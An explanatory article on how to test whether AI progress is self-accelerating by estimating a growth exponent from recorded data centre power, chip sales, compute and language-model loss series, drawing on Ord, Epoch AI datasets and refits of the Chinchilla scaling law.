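# Testing a growth exponent for AI from observed power, chip, data and loss series

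## What a growth exponent is and what it decides

A growth exponent measures how the speed at which something improves depends on the level it has already reached. For AI, the thing that improves is capability, written I, a single number that researchers build from benchmark scores or from the average error of a model's predictions. The exponent, written p, is the percentage rise in the speed of improvement when capability rises by one percent. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2.

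The number matters because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. They write code for new models and run experiments on them, and a better model may do this work better, so progress can feed on itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Feedback alone does not guarantee one. If each gain makes the next gain only slightly easier to get, progress can still slow down. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that is common in recent models of this loop:

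dI/dt = k I^p

The left side is the speed of improvement, and k is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate, g, which is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of I. A doubling each year is a growth rate of 0.69 log points.

g = k I^(p − 1)

So as capability rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and increases if p is above 1.

### Solving the equation

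At p = 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, I(t) = I₀ e^(kt), where I₀ is the starting level. For every other p it is

I(t) = [I₀^(1 − p) − (p − 1) k t]^(1/(1 − p)).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows forever and capability grows as a power of time, linearly at p = 0 and as the square of time at p = 1/2. Capability has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at a definite date. Because the power outside the bracket is then negative, capability goes to infinity at that date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

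The date has a simple form. Differentiating g = k I^(p − 1) shows that 1/g, the time capability takes to multiply by about 2.72 at its current pace, falls by p − 1 years in every year. It therefore reaches zero after

T = 1 / ((p − 1) g),

with g the growth rate today. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach the same result in other letters: they write the exponent as 1 + φ and find the singularity at 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀^φ is the initial growth rate.

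If growth starts at 1 log point a year, the singularity is 1 year away at p = 2, 10 years away at p = 1.1 and 100 years away at p = 1.01. The table shows the first six months of five paths that start at that rate.

| p | Growth rate after six months (log points a year) | Capability after six months (start = 1) | Time from start to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.56 | none |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.65 | none |
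| 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.65 | 100 years |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.67 | 10 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 year |

After six months, the growth paths for exponents of 1, 1.01 and 1.1 differ by little more than one percent, although the path for 1 never reaches a singularity and the path for 1.1 reaches one within a decade. An estimate of 1.05 ± 0.05 is therefore consistent with a singularity in ten years, a later one, or none at all.

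The current growth rate affects when a singularity would occur, but not whether one occurs. A capability index that currently triples every year never reaches a singularity if p = 0.9, while one that currently grows by 0.05 log points a year reaches one in 40 years if p = 1.5. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same point with a different model, in which large budgets or more researchers can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and a self-amplifying process can at first be too slow to notice.

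Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. In his view, something the model leaves out must take over before the singular date. Similarly, an exponential equation can fit a population's growth well for a long time, until crowding sets in. A curve that heads for infinity can also describe a long stretch of real progress and fail near the end.

### Growth that outruns every exponential and stays finite

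Nothing obliges the speed of improvement to follow a fixed power of capability. Suppose it is some other positive function, f(I). Crossing a small interval dI then takes a time dI/f(I), and the time to climb from today's level to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

T = ∫ dI / f(I), from I₀ to infinity.

A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. For f(I) = k I^p, that means p above 1, which gives back the formula above. Bounds on f are enough to apply the condition. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that if the speed is at least a constant times I^p, with p above 1, at every level from today's upward, the singularity comes no later than the power-law date. It also proves that no singularity can occur if the speed never exceeds a constant multiple of a function for which this integral is infinite. For the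 first result, the paper's formula for a start below the level where the lower bound begins to hold gives a negative time, so only the version for a start above that level is usable.

When f(I) is a pure power of I, growth is faster than exponential exactly when it is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. With other functions, growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. Ord's example is f(I) = I log I, with capability written as A instead of I. The growth rate is log I, which rises without limit, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(I log I) is log log I, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so the solution, the double exponential I(t) = I₀^(e^t), is finite at every date.

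Ord offers a mechanism that could produce this form of growth. In it, capability is the number of AI researchers at work, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from each other. Ord also notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier favoured the same form because it avoids reaching infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues call it a "Type I" explosion when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and a "Type II" explosion when growth reaches infinity in finite time.

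In this example, even exact measurements lead to a false prediction of a singularity. When speed is I log I, the slope of speed against capability on logarithmic axes is 1 + 1/log I. The slope is 1.22 at I = 100 and 1.07 at I = one million, and it never falls to 1. Suppose someone measures both the slope and the growth rate without error at I = 100, with time in years, and puts them into the formula for T. The growth rate is 4.6 and the slope exceeds 1 by 0.217. Their product is 1, so the formula puts the singularity one year away. Equally exact measurements made at any later time also put it one year away.

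If the logarithm is squared, giving a speed of I(log I)², growth does lead to a singularity, and the slope at I = 10,000 is also 1.22. A single reading of 1.22, however precise, is therefore compatible with either outcome, a singularity or none. The outcome depends on how the slope behaves at levels of I that nobody has yet observed.

### Feedback loops take time

The differential equation also assumes that each gain in capability immediately raises the speed of improvement. In practice, a laboratory has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

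With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of I = 1, capability reaches infinity after one year in continuous time. If the same rule instead operates in one-year steps, each year's gain is the square of the level at the start of that year, and capability runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then past three million. This growth is doubly exponential, but capability is finite in every year because only finitely many loops fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true under a steeper rule, or if the loops get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. A plot of the yearly gains against the level on logarithmic axes would have a slope of exactly 2, so the estimate of p would be right even though the singularity that the continuous formula predicts would not occur.

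A looped process can reach a singularity only if its generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period. Loops of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet this condition because they add up to one year. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the condition is met, the size of the gains hardly matters, and adding a fixed amount in every loop is enough. Ord's illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

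Ord thinks it very unlikely that real loops can shrink this way. A loop takes decades if it requires a successor to today's chip-printing technology, months if it requires better training methods, and seconds if it only changes the software wrapped around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements. If the generation time falls to some minimum and stays there, and each loop multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth accelerates for a while and then becomes exponential again at a higher rate. Burtsev finds a related limit in a model where a small extra gain in capability produces a further gain, at most R times as large, after a fixed delay. The growth rate in that model cannot exceed ln(R) divided by the delay, however much research is done. With R = 2 and a delay of six months,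 the limit is one doubling every six months.

An exponent above 1 is still important, because the argument from generation time removes the infinity at the end of the path but may leave most of the acceleration in place. If p = 1.1, the initial growth rate is 1 log point a year, as before, and the loop takes three months, the continuous equation should be a tolerable guide until the time capability needs to multiply by 2.72 has fallen to about three months. That happens after seven and a half years, when capability has risen about a million-fold. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would put a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

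An estimate above 1 therefore suggests only that the growth rate rose with the level of capability over the range the data cover. Using it to predict the date of a singularity requires two further assumptions, that the exponent will hold at higher levels and that the loops will keep getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord counts a measured slope above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as some evidence against, but calls that evidence limited and recommends watching how the slope changes and how far the generation time can fall. A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

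### Measuring a slope instead of computing a future

Jafari and colleagues describe their tests as working "without simulation", meaning only that the tests use recorded data and don't require a forecast of future AI. They take a recorded series of capability, compute the speed of improvement between successive dates, plot the logarithm of speed against the logarithm of capability over a moving window, and fit a line. The slope of the line is their estimate of p, and they check whether it exceeds 1 by more than sampling error would explain.

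An integrated model works in the opposite direction, starting from parameters and computing the growth that follows. One example is *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), a computer model of the world economy from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its documentation describes its core as an "automation feedback loop", in which investment buys computation, computation trains and runs more capable AI, AI takes over tasks, and the larger economy invests more. The user sets the parameters. The program then chooses, among other things, how much output to put into chips and research each year and how to split computing between training models and running them, so as to maximize the discounted value of consumption. It usually covers 80 years in one-year steps and returns curves for output, automation and investment.

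GATE takes the returns to hardware and software research as inputs and computes a path, whereas a slope test estimates an exponent from the recorded path. GATE therefore cannot replace a measurement of p, and one of its simplifications makes this clearer. Epoch AI left out AI's effect on productivity in the wider economy, partly because including it would produce hyperbolic growth (the kind that p above 1 produces) for many parameter values, and unbounded consumption is hard for an optimising program to handle.

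An analyst with three uncertain quantities and a formula that combines them may draw thousands of random values for each, apply the formula to each set of draws and report the spread of the answers. This carries uncertainty through a calculation. It can look like simulation, but it isn't, because nothing in it moves forward in time.

### The recorded series and the two kinds of estimate

Jafari and colleagues name four kinds of record that such tests can draw on. The first is the electric power that data centres can obtain, which limits how many chips can run. The second is fabrication capacity, the number of AI chips that manufacturers can make in a given period, which depends on silicon wafers, the advanced packaging that joins a chip's parts, and high-bandwidth memory. Power and chips together set the supply of compute, the arithmetic that trains and runs models. The third is the size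 of the datasets available for training. The fourth is loss, a model's average prediction error on data held back from training, where lower is better. The first three are resources, but loss is a result, so it can serve both as a raw measure of capability and as a measure of how much extra compute improves a model.

Researchers use records like these to estimate two numbers. One is p, which they can estimate directly as a slope or, as Jafari and colleagues also propose, as a sum of separate contributions from algorithms and from each resource. The other is the returns to research, r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The threshold for both p and r is 1. In the economic model that Ord examines, where AI does all the research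 on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent for efficiency exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Away from the threshold the two numbers differ, so an r of 1.2 does not mean a p of 1.2. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p.) Estimating p directly requires only dated measurements of capability, whereas estimating r requires a measure of research effort.

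## From electric power and chip production to compute

An AI chip turns electricity into arithmetic, so an analyst can work out how much arithmetic a group of chips does in a second from either the electricity or the chips. With C for compute in operations per second, the two routes are

C = W × e × u

C = N × s × u

In the first equation, W is the power supply in watts (joules per second) and e is the number of operations the hardware performs per joule at full speed. In the second, N is the number of working chips and s is the peak speed of one chip. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver, and it is the same in both. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so growth rates add:

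g_C = g_W + g_e + g_u = g_N + g_s + g_u

If power doubles in a year (0.69 log points) and operations per joule rise by half (0.41), compute triples (1.10), provided utilisation stays the same.

The two routes agree only if W = N × (s/e), where s/e is the number of watts one chip needs. The power supply must therefore match the total needs of the chips counted. If there is more power than the chips need, some halls are probably still empty, or other machines share the supply. If there is less, some chips may be waiting for a building, owners may have retired old ones, or the chip count may be too high. Comparing the routes can't reveal an error in utilisation, because u appears in both.

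Most published series measure capacity and leave out utilisation, u. Utilisation can't pass 100%, so it can't drive growth for long, but it can matter over a short record. A rise from 30% to 40% in two years would add 0.14 log points a year to compute growth. If W is metered electricity, it already reflects part of u, because idle servers draw less power. Multiplying it by u would then count some of the idle time twice.

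### Operations per chip and per joule

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, expresses every chip in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its rated peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that laboratories now use widely. Google's TPU v7 has a rated peak about 2.3 times as high, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, which differ from the speeds chips reach in practice.

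The number of operations per joule depends on which equipment's power is counted. The H100 chip alone is rated at 700 watts, which gives 2.8 trillion operations per joule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,275 watts for each H100's share of server power and about 14% more for other computing equipment. This brings the chip's total IT power to 1,453 watts, which gives 1.36 trillion operations per joule. Including cooling and other building loads lowers the figure to roughly 1 trillion. A constant factor like this cancels out of a growth rate, but changing definitions partway through a series creates a false jump.

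The same calculation for the GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, gives 2.4 trillion operations per joule of IT power, about 1.8 times the H100's figure. Nvidia began selling the two generations a little over two years apart, so the best available efficiency rose by nearly 30% a year. Physics limits the number of operations per joule, so this term can't grow forever.

### The record of chip sales

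No chip maker publishes a complete sales count, so Epoch AI infers sales from company revenue, chip prices, analysts' estimates and occasional disclosures. Most of its 90% intervals for a single chip and quarter run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists units, computing capacity and rated power for each chip and quarter. A year's growth in capacity can therefore be split into growth in units and in capacity per chip, or into growth in power and in capacity per watt. The comparison below leaves out Amazon's first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips because the table has no power figure for them.

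| Chips sold in the quarter | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Ratio | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (millions) | 2.00 | 2.70 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.66 | 1.44 | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| Rated chip power (gigawatts) | 1.06 | 2.12 | 1.99 | 0.69 |
| H100-equivalents per kilowatt | 1.23 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Computing capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | 1.31 | 3.89 | 2.96 | 1.09 |

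The first two rows add up to 1.09 log points, and so do the next two. This agreement isn't evidence that the data are right, because Epoch AI calculated power by multiplying each chip count by the chip's rated watts. Better chips contributed far more to the growth than additional chips, but they also needed about 48% more power each, so efficiency rose much less than speed. Growth in the number of chips is also sensitive to which chips are included. Putting Amazon's older chips back lowers it from 1.35-fold to 1.20-fold, but lowers growth in capacity only from 3.0-fold to 2.9-fold.

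Epoch AI's newest result, from October 2026, covers a longer period. The computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 2023 surge, led by the H100, followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown after 2024 were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

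An earlier Epoch AI estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It came from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, measured in H100-equivalents, from 2022 on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a growth rate for chips, and others have taken it for growth in the stock of chips, but both readings are wrong. October's estimate uses the same quantity as the earlier one, so a change in definition doesn't explain the difference.

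The difference between the 3.3-fold annual growth rate and October's figure comes mostly from the period covered. In the January table, sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year before. A line fitted from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 gives growth of about 2.7-fold a year, close to October's figure, so revised data and the extra quarters explain little of the difference. The 3.3-fold rate averages a boom with the slower growth after it, and projecting it forward from 2026 assumes that part of the boom will return. Starting earlier lowers the average again. An older Epoch AI estimate, for Nvidia chips alone, had total computing power growing 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

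The 3.3 estimate also depends on small choices about which data to include. The same kind of fit to the table's fourteen complete quarters gives 3.9-fold growth. Adding the two quarters that Epoch AI flags as incomplete, the last of which contains less than four weeks of Nvidia's sales, lowers the result to 3.4, and the published fit may have included them. Adding companies partway through the series raises the estimate. Data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, and those companies supplied a quarter of the capacity in the table in the first three months of that year. Fitting the same fourteen quarters with only Nvidia and Google gives 3.6 instead of 3.9. All of these values lie inside the published interval, but a test of whether growth is speeding up has to detect changes of about this size.

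For some chipmakers, Epoch AI derives its quarterly figures by spreading sales evenly over fiscal quarters, half-years or years. Its estimate for Huawei's Ascend 910C is 12,500 chips in every quarter of 2024 and 150,000 in every quarter of 2025, but production surely rose more gradually than that.

### Sales and the installed stock

Models run on the chips that exist, not only on those sold last quarter, so the stock is closer to what the identities call for. By the end of September 2024 the chips in the January table added up to 5.0 million H100-equivalents sold since the start of 2022. A year later the total was 16.5 million, a 3.3-fold rise, while quarterly sales had risen 2.9-fold. (The match with the published 3.3 is a coincidence.)

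The stock grew faster because it was still catching up with the boom of 2023. If sales settle at a constant growth rate, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. This affects growth exponents estimated from hardware. If retirements are few, the speed at which the stock rises equals sales, so the slope of log speed on log level is the growth rate of sales divided by the growth rate of the stock. For the year to September 2025 that is 1.05/1.20, or 0.88. This is below the threshold of 1 mostly because of the boom, which ended before the measurements began.

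Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This is acceptable while the stock multiplies every year, because Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years and few are that old. The omission would start to matter if sales flattened.

### The record of electric power

Epoch AI estimates power for individual large AI data centres, which it finds through announcements and permits and studies in satellite images. When it knows which chips a site contains, it multiplies their number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it often infers the power from the visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate of IT power made this way falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site's power can check its chip count only if there is separate evidence for the power.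 If Epoch AI computed the power from the chips, multiplying it by operations per joule only returns the compute of the chips already counted.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. In June, Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second growth factor by the first gives about 1.43-fold annual growth in compute per watt, close to the 1.49-fold in the sales table.

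The record for the largest AI data center rises in steps, and the record site is a poor proxy for the world's total compute. In early November 2026 the largest site was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. Later that month Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts. New Carlisle had 83% as much power as Colossus 2 but only 55% as much computing capacity, because it runs Amazon's less efficient chips. Compute at the record site has also grown faster than world chip sales since 2024. A larger share of new chips may be going to giant campuses, which can raise the record without raising the world total.

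An older dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers a longer period, with public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled each year, according to Epoch AI's summary, *Trends in AI supercomputers*. Performance per watt therefore grew about 1.25-fold a year. The same performance growth came from using 1.6-fold more chips and 1.6-fold faster chips each year, according to figures quoted in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*.

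Data centers also use less power than their capacity, typically averaging 60 to 80% of it because of idle time and maintenance. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covered in late November had a capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for IT equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other building loads. At 60 to 80% of the larger figure, they would use 107 to 143 terawatt-hours in a full year.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that this would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which is growth of only about 15% a year. The total includes the many data centres that run websites, email and company accounts, and their slower growth hides much of what AI is adding. The 2030 figure is a forecast, so it can't be used in a test on recorded data.

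### Working out one company's compute both ways

OpenAI makes a good test case because it has disclosed its power capacity at the end of three years: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

To convert power to compute, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, shifted by the time chips take to go from sale to operation. It assumes this delay is between 1.5 and 6 months. If the delay was longer, fewer of the chips running at the end of 2025 were from the efficient new generation, so each gigawatt provided less compute. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for the computers.

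In 2025 OpenAI's electric power rose 3.2-fold, or 1.15 log points. Compute per watt rose 1.43-fold in Epoch AI's central estimate, or 0.36 log points. The sum is 1.51 log points, so compute rose 4.5-fold over the year.

OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of compute growth that does not rely on the power figures. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at each year-end and divided it by the hourly rental price of an H100 to estimate how many chips OpenAI was renting. The result is 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, a 3.2-fold increase.

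The two methods differ by 6% for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending figure is about a third higher than the power figure. An error at either date affects the growth estimate. The 90% intervals for 2024 overlap substantially (276,000 to 485,000 from power, 297,000 to 773,000 from spending), so neither method is clearly wrong. OpenAI's spending may have risen faster or slower within the year than Epoch AI assumed, or some of it may have bought compute that the power figure leaves out. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since a disclosed 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Power could therefore have risen between 7-fold and 13-fold over the two years.

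Even for the company with the best public record, compute grew between roughly 3-fold and 4.5-fold in 2025, or 1.2 to 1.5 log points. A change in growth from one year to the next would have to be larger than this gap of about 0.3 log points to show up clearly.

### Chips that are not running, and numbers that change

Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, while Epoch AI's January table lists 2.5 million shipped by the end of 2025. Some of the difference may be chips that had been delivered but not yet installed or powered, since the table counts deliveries. Some may be error, as Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium estimates than in those for any other maker. The chip counts can't separate the two explanations, but a meter reading from Amazon's sites would help a lot, because uninstalled chips draw no power.

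Building delays can put data centers months behind forecast. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100-equivalents on 21 June, but the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that level on 19 October. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was due to reach a million on 1 October and had 770,000 in late November. A series that fills in missing months with planned completion dates would therefore overstate installed compute, by different amounts at different sites.

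Corrections to compute estimates can be mistaken for growth. On 28 October 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimate for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents. Four days later it recorded new construction that brought the site to 1,019,000. Comparing only the first and last figures would make the site appear to double in less than a week, but half of the increase was a correction. At Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, a correction in November cut estimated compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips the site contained, so its earlier figure for operations per joule was badly wrong. The changelog lists corrections separately from construction, and a careful analyst would recompute the whole series after each correction instead of appending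 new figures to old ones.

### When one input holds back the rest

Every AI chip needs memory, packaging and logic dies, the pieces cut from wafers that do the arithmetic. The scarcest of these sets the output:

chips made = min(chips the wafers allow, chips the packaging allows, chips the memory allows)

Chip output grows only as fast as its limiting input, so the growth rates of the inputs can't be added together. If packaging is scarce, output grows at the same rate as packaging, and doubling the supply of wafers only adds spare capacity. A wafer series then tracks that spare capacity instead of output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, not logic dies, had limited AI chip production in 2025. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI found that packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and that memory shortages followed through 2025. A growth rate estimated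 across that change mixes the growth of two industries.

Memory stayed scarce even as its supply grew. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped so far have a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move in and out of memory, of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year. Demand rose partly because newer chips use more memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has 76% more than the H100. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by spring 2026. The main uncertainty in the bandwidth series is the mix of H100s and H200s, which Nvidia reports together. Epoch AI modelled the shift from H100s to H200s as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six public facts about production.

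The number of working chips is the smaller of the number delivered and the number the available power can run, so extra chips add no compute at a site that has run out of electricity. Adding the growth of power to the growth of chip production would count the same compute twice.

Proposals for new sites show what developers want to build, but they may never become working capacity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), a survey of sites above 100 megawatts, found that the total power of sites proposed in the first half of 2026 kept up with 2025's record pace. Developers of the largest proposed sites plan to generate all their own electricity off the grid, which would make sense if they expect grid connections to arrive too late. Some data centers can be built on empty land in under two years, so a slow grid connection can determine when the chips start running.

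### From capacity to agents and training runs

Measured hardware growth also depends on what the hardware is used for. An AI agent writes long outputs one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory. Memory bandwidth and the links between chips can then matter more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for both. By that index, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The natural logs are 1.53 and 0.96, so using the index instead of arithmetic capacity raises the growth rate by more than half. If agents do a growing share of AI research, the capacity to run them is probably closer to the input that feeds back into progress. Arithmetic capacity is still the better match for training compute, which researchers count in operations.

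Training compute is a total for one run, so it also depends on how long the run lasts and what share of the hardware it gets. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The Abilene campus could perform that many in about nine days at a third of its peak 8-bit speed, so the size of the biggest campus did not limit the largest known run.

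Short windows give imprecise growth estimates for this series, as they do for the others. Across all notable models, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For roughly the last two years of that period, the central estimate was almost the same, 4.4, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8.

Fivefold growth in training compute is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024. Developers can sustain the gap for a while by training for longer or by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest AI developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, little more than a third of the total sold. OpenAI's compute quadrupled that year, faster than sales grew, but research did not get all of the increase because the share used to serve customers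 rose to about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that total chip production would eventually have to speed up for scaling to continue. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and speeding up further at that scale would require large changes in the economy.

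## What dataset growth and falling loss add

Power and chips determine how much arithmetic is available, and records of loss show how much a model improves when it gets more. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. At a loss of 2, the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

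Analysts use these records to estimate how loss responds to compute at a given date and how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, has grown.

### The scaling law and its refit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The team described the final loss as a sum of three terms:

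L = L∞ + G/N^x + H/D^y

N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run's total compute is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model has to read fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint gives

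N ∝ C^(y/(x + y)) and D ∝ C^(x/(x + y)).

If x and y are equal, model and dataset size both grow as the square root of compute. Under an earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, most new compute went into model size, so ten times the compute meant 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team tested its own rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

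The published fit was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

It had a problem. It implied that parameters should grow as C^0.46, while two other methods in the same paper, which did not use the formula, gave 0.50 and 0.49. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

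which agrees with the other two methods. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the published constants had biased their predictions. Rounding does real damage here because the exponents act on numbers in the billions and trillions. Rounding 0.3658 to 0.37 lowers the data term for Chinchilla by 11%.

The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that tight would have required over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from the original figure that the interval on the parameter exponent should be about 0.045 wide, not the reported 0.001. It also offers an innocent explanation, that each resampled fit may have started from the finished solution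 instead of from scratch. This common shortcut reproduces the narrow interval.

The correction changes little for practical training decisions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per parameter varies as C^((x − y)/(x + y)), which hardly changes when x and y are close. The correction matters more for measuring progress, because a capability scale built from the distance to the loss floor depends on which fit is used. The two fits predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97, but the part above the floor is 0.25 in the first and 0.16 in the second.

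Extrapolation is a further weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the three-term formula fits Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicts the larger runs less well, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. One of the gaps tested was 50-fold, which frontier training runs would cover in under two and a half years if their compute grew fivefold a year.

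### The loss reduction from ten times the compute

A third set of constants gives a simple example because its two exponents are equal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a public collection of web text, with x = y = 0.3527, a floor of 1.869, G = 521 and H = 1,488. The first row of the table uses Gopher's compute budget.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best dataset (tokens) | Model term | Data term | Loss |
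|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.078 | 0.078 | 2.025 |
| 5.76 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.34 trillion | 0.052 | 0.052 | 1.973 |
| 5.76 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 13.7 trillion | 0.035 | 0.035 | 1.938 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.052, which is 2.6% of the total but a third of the part above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes a third of what remains above the floor, lowering the loss by only 0.035.

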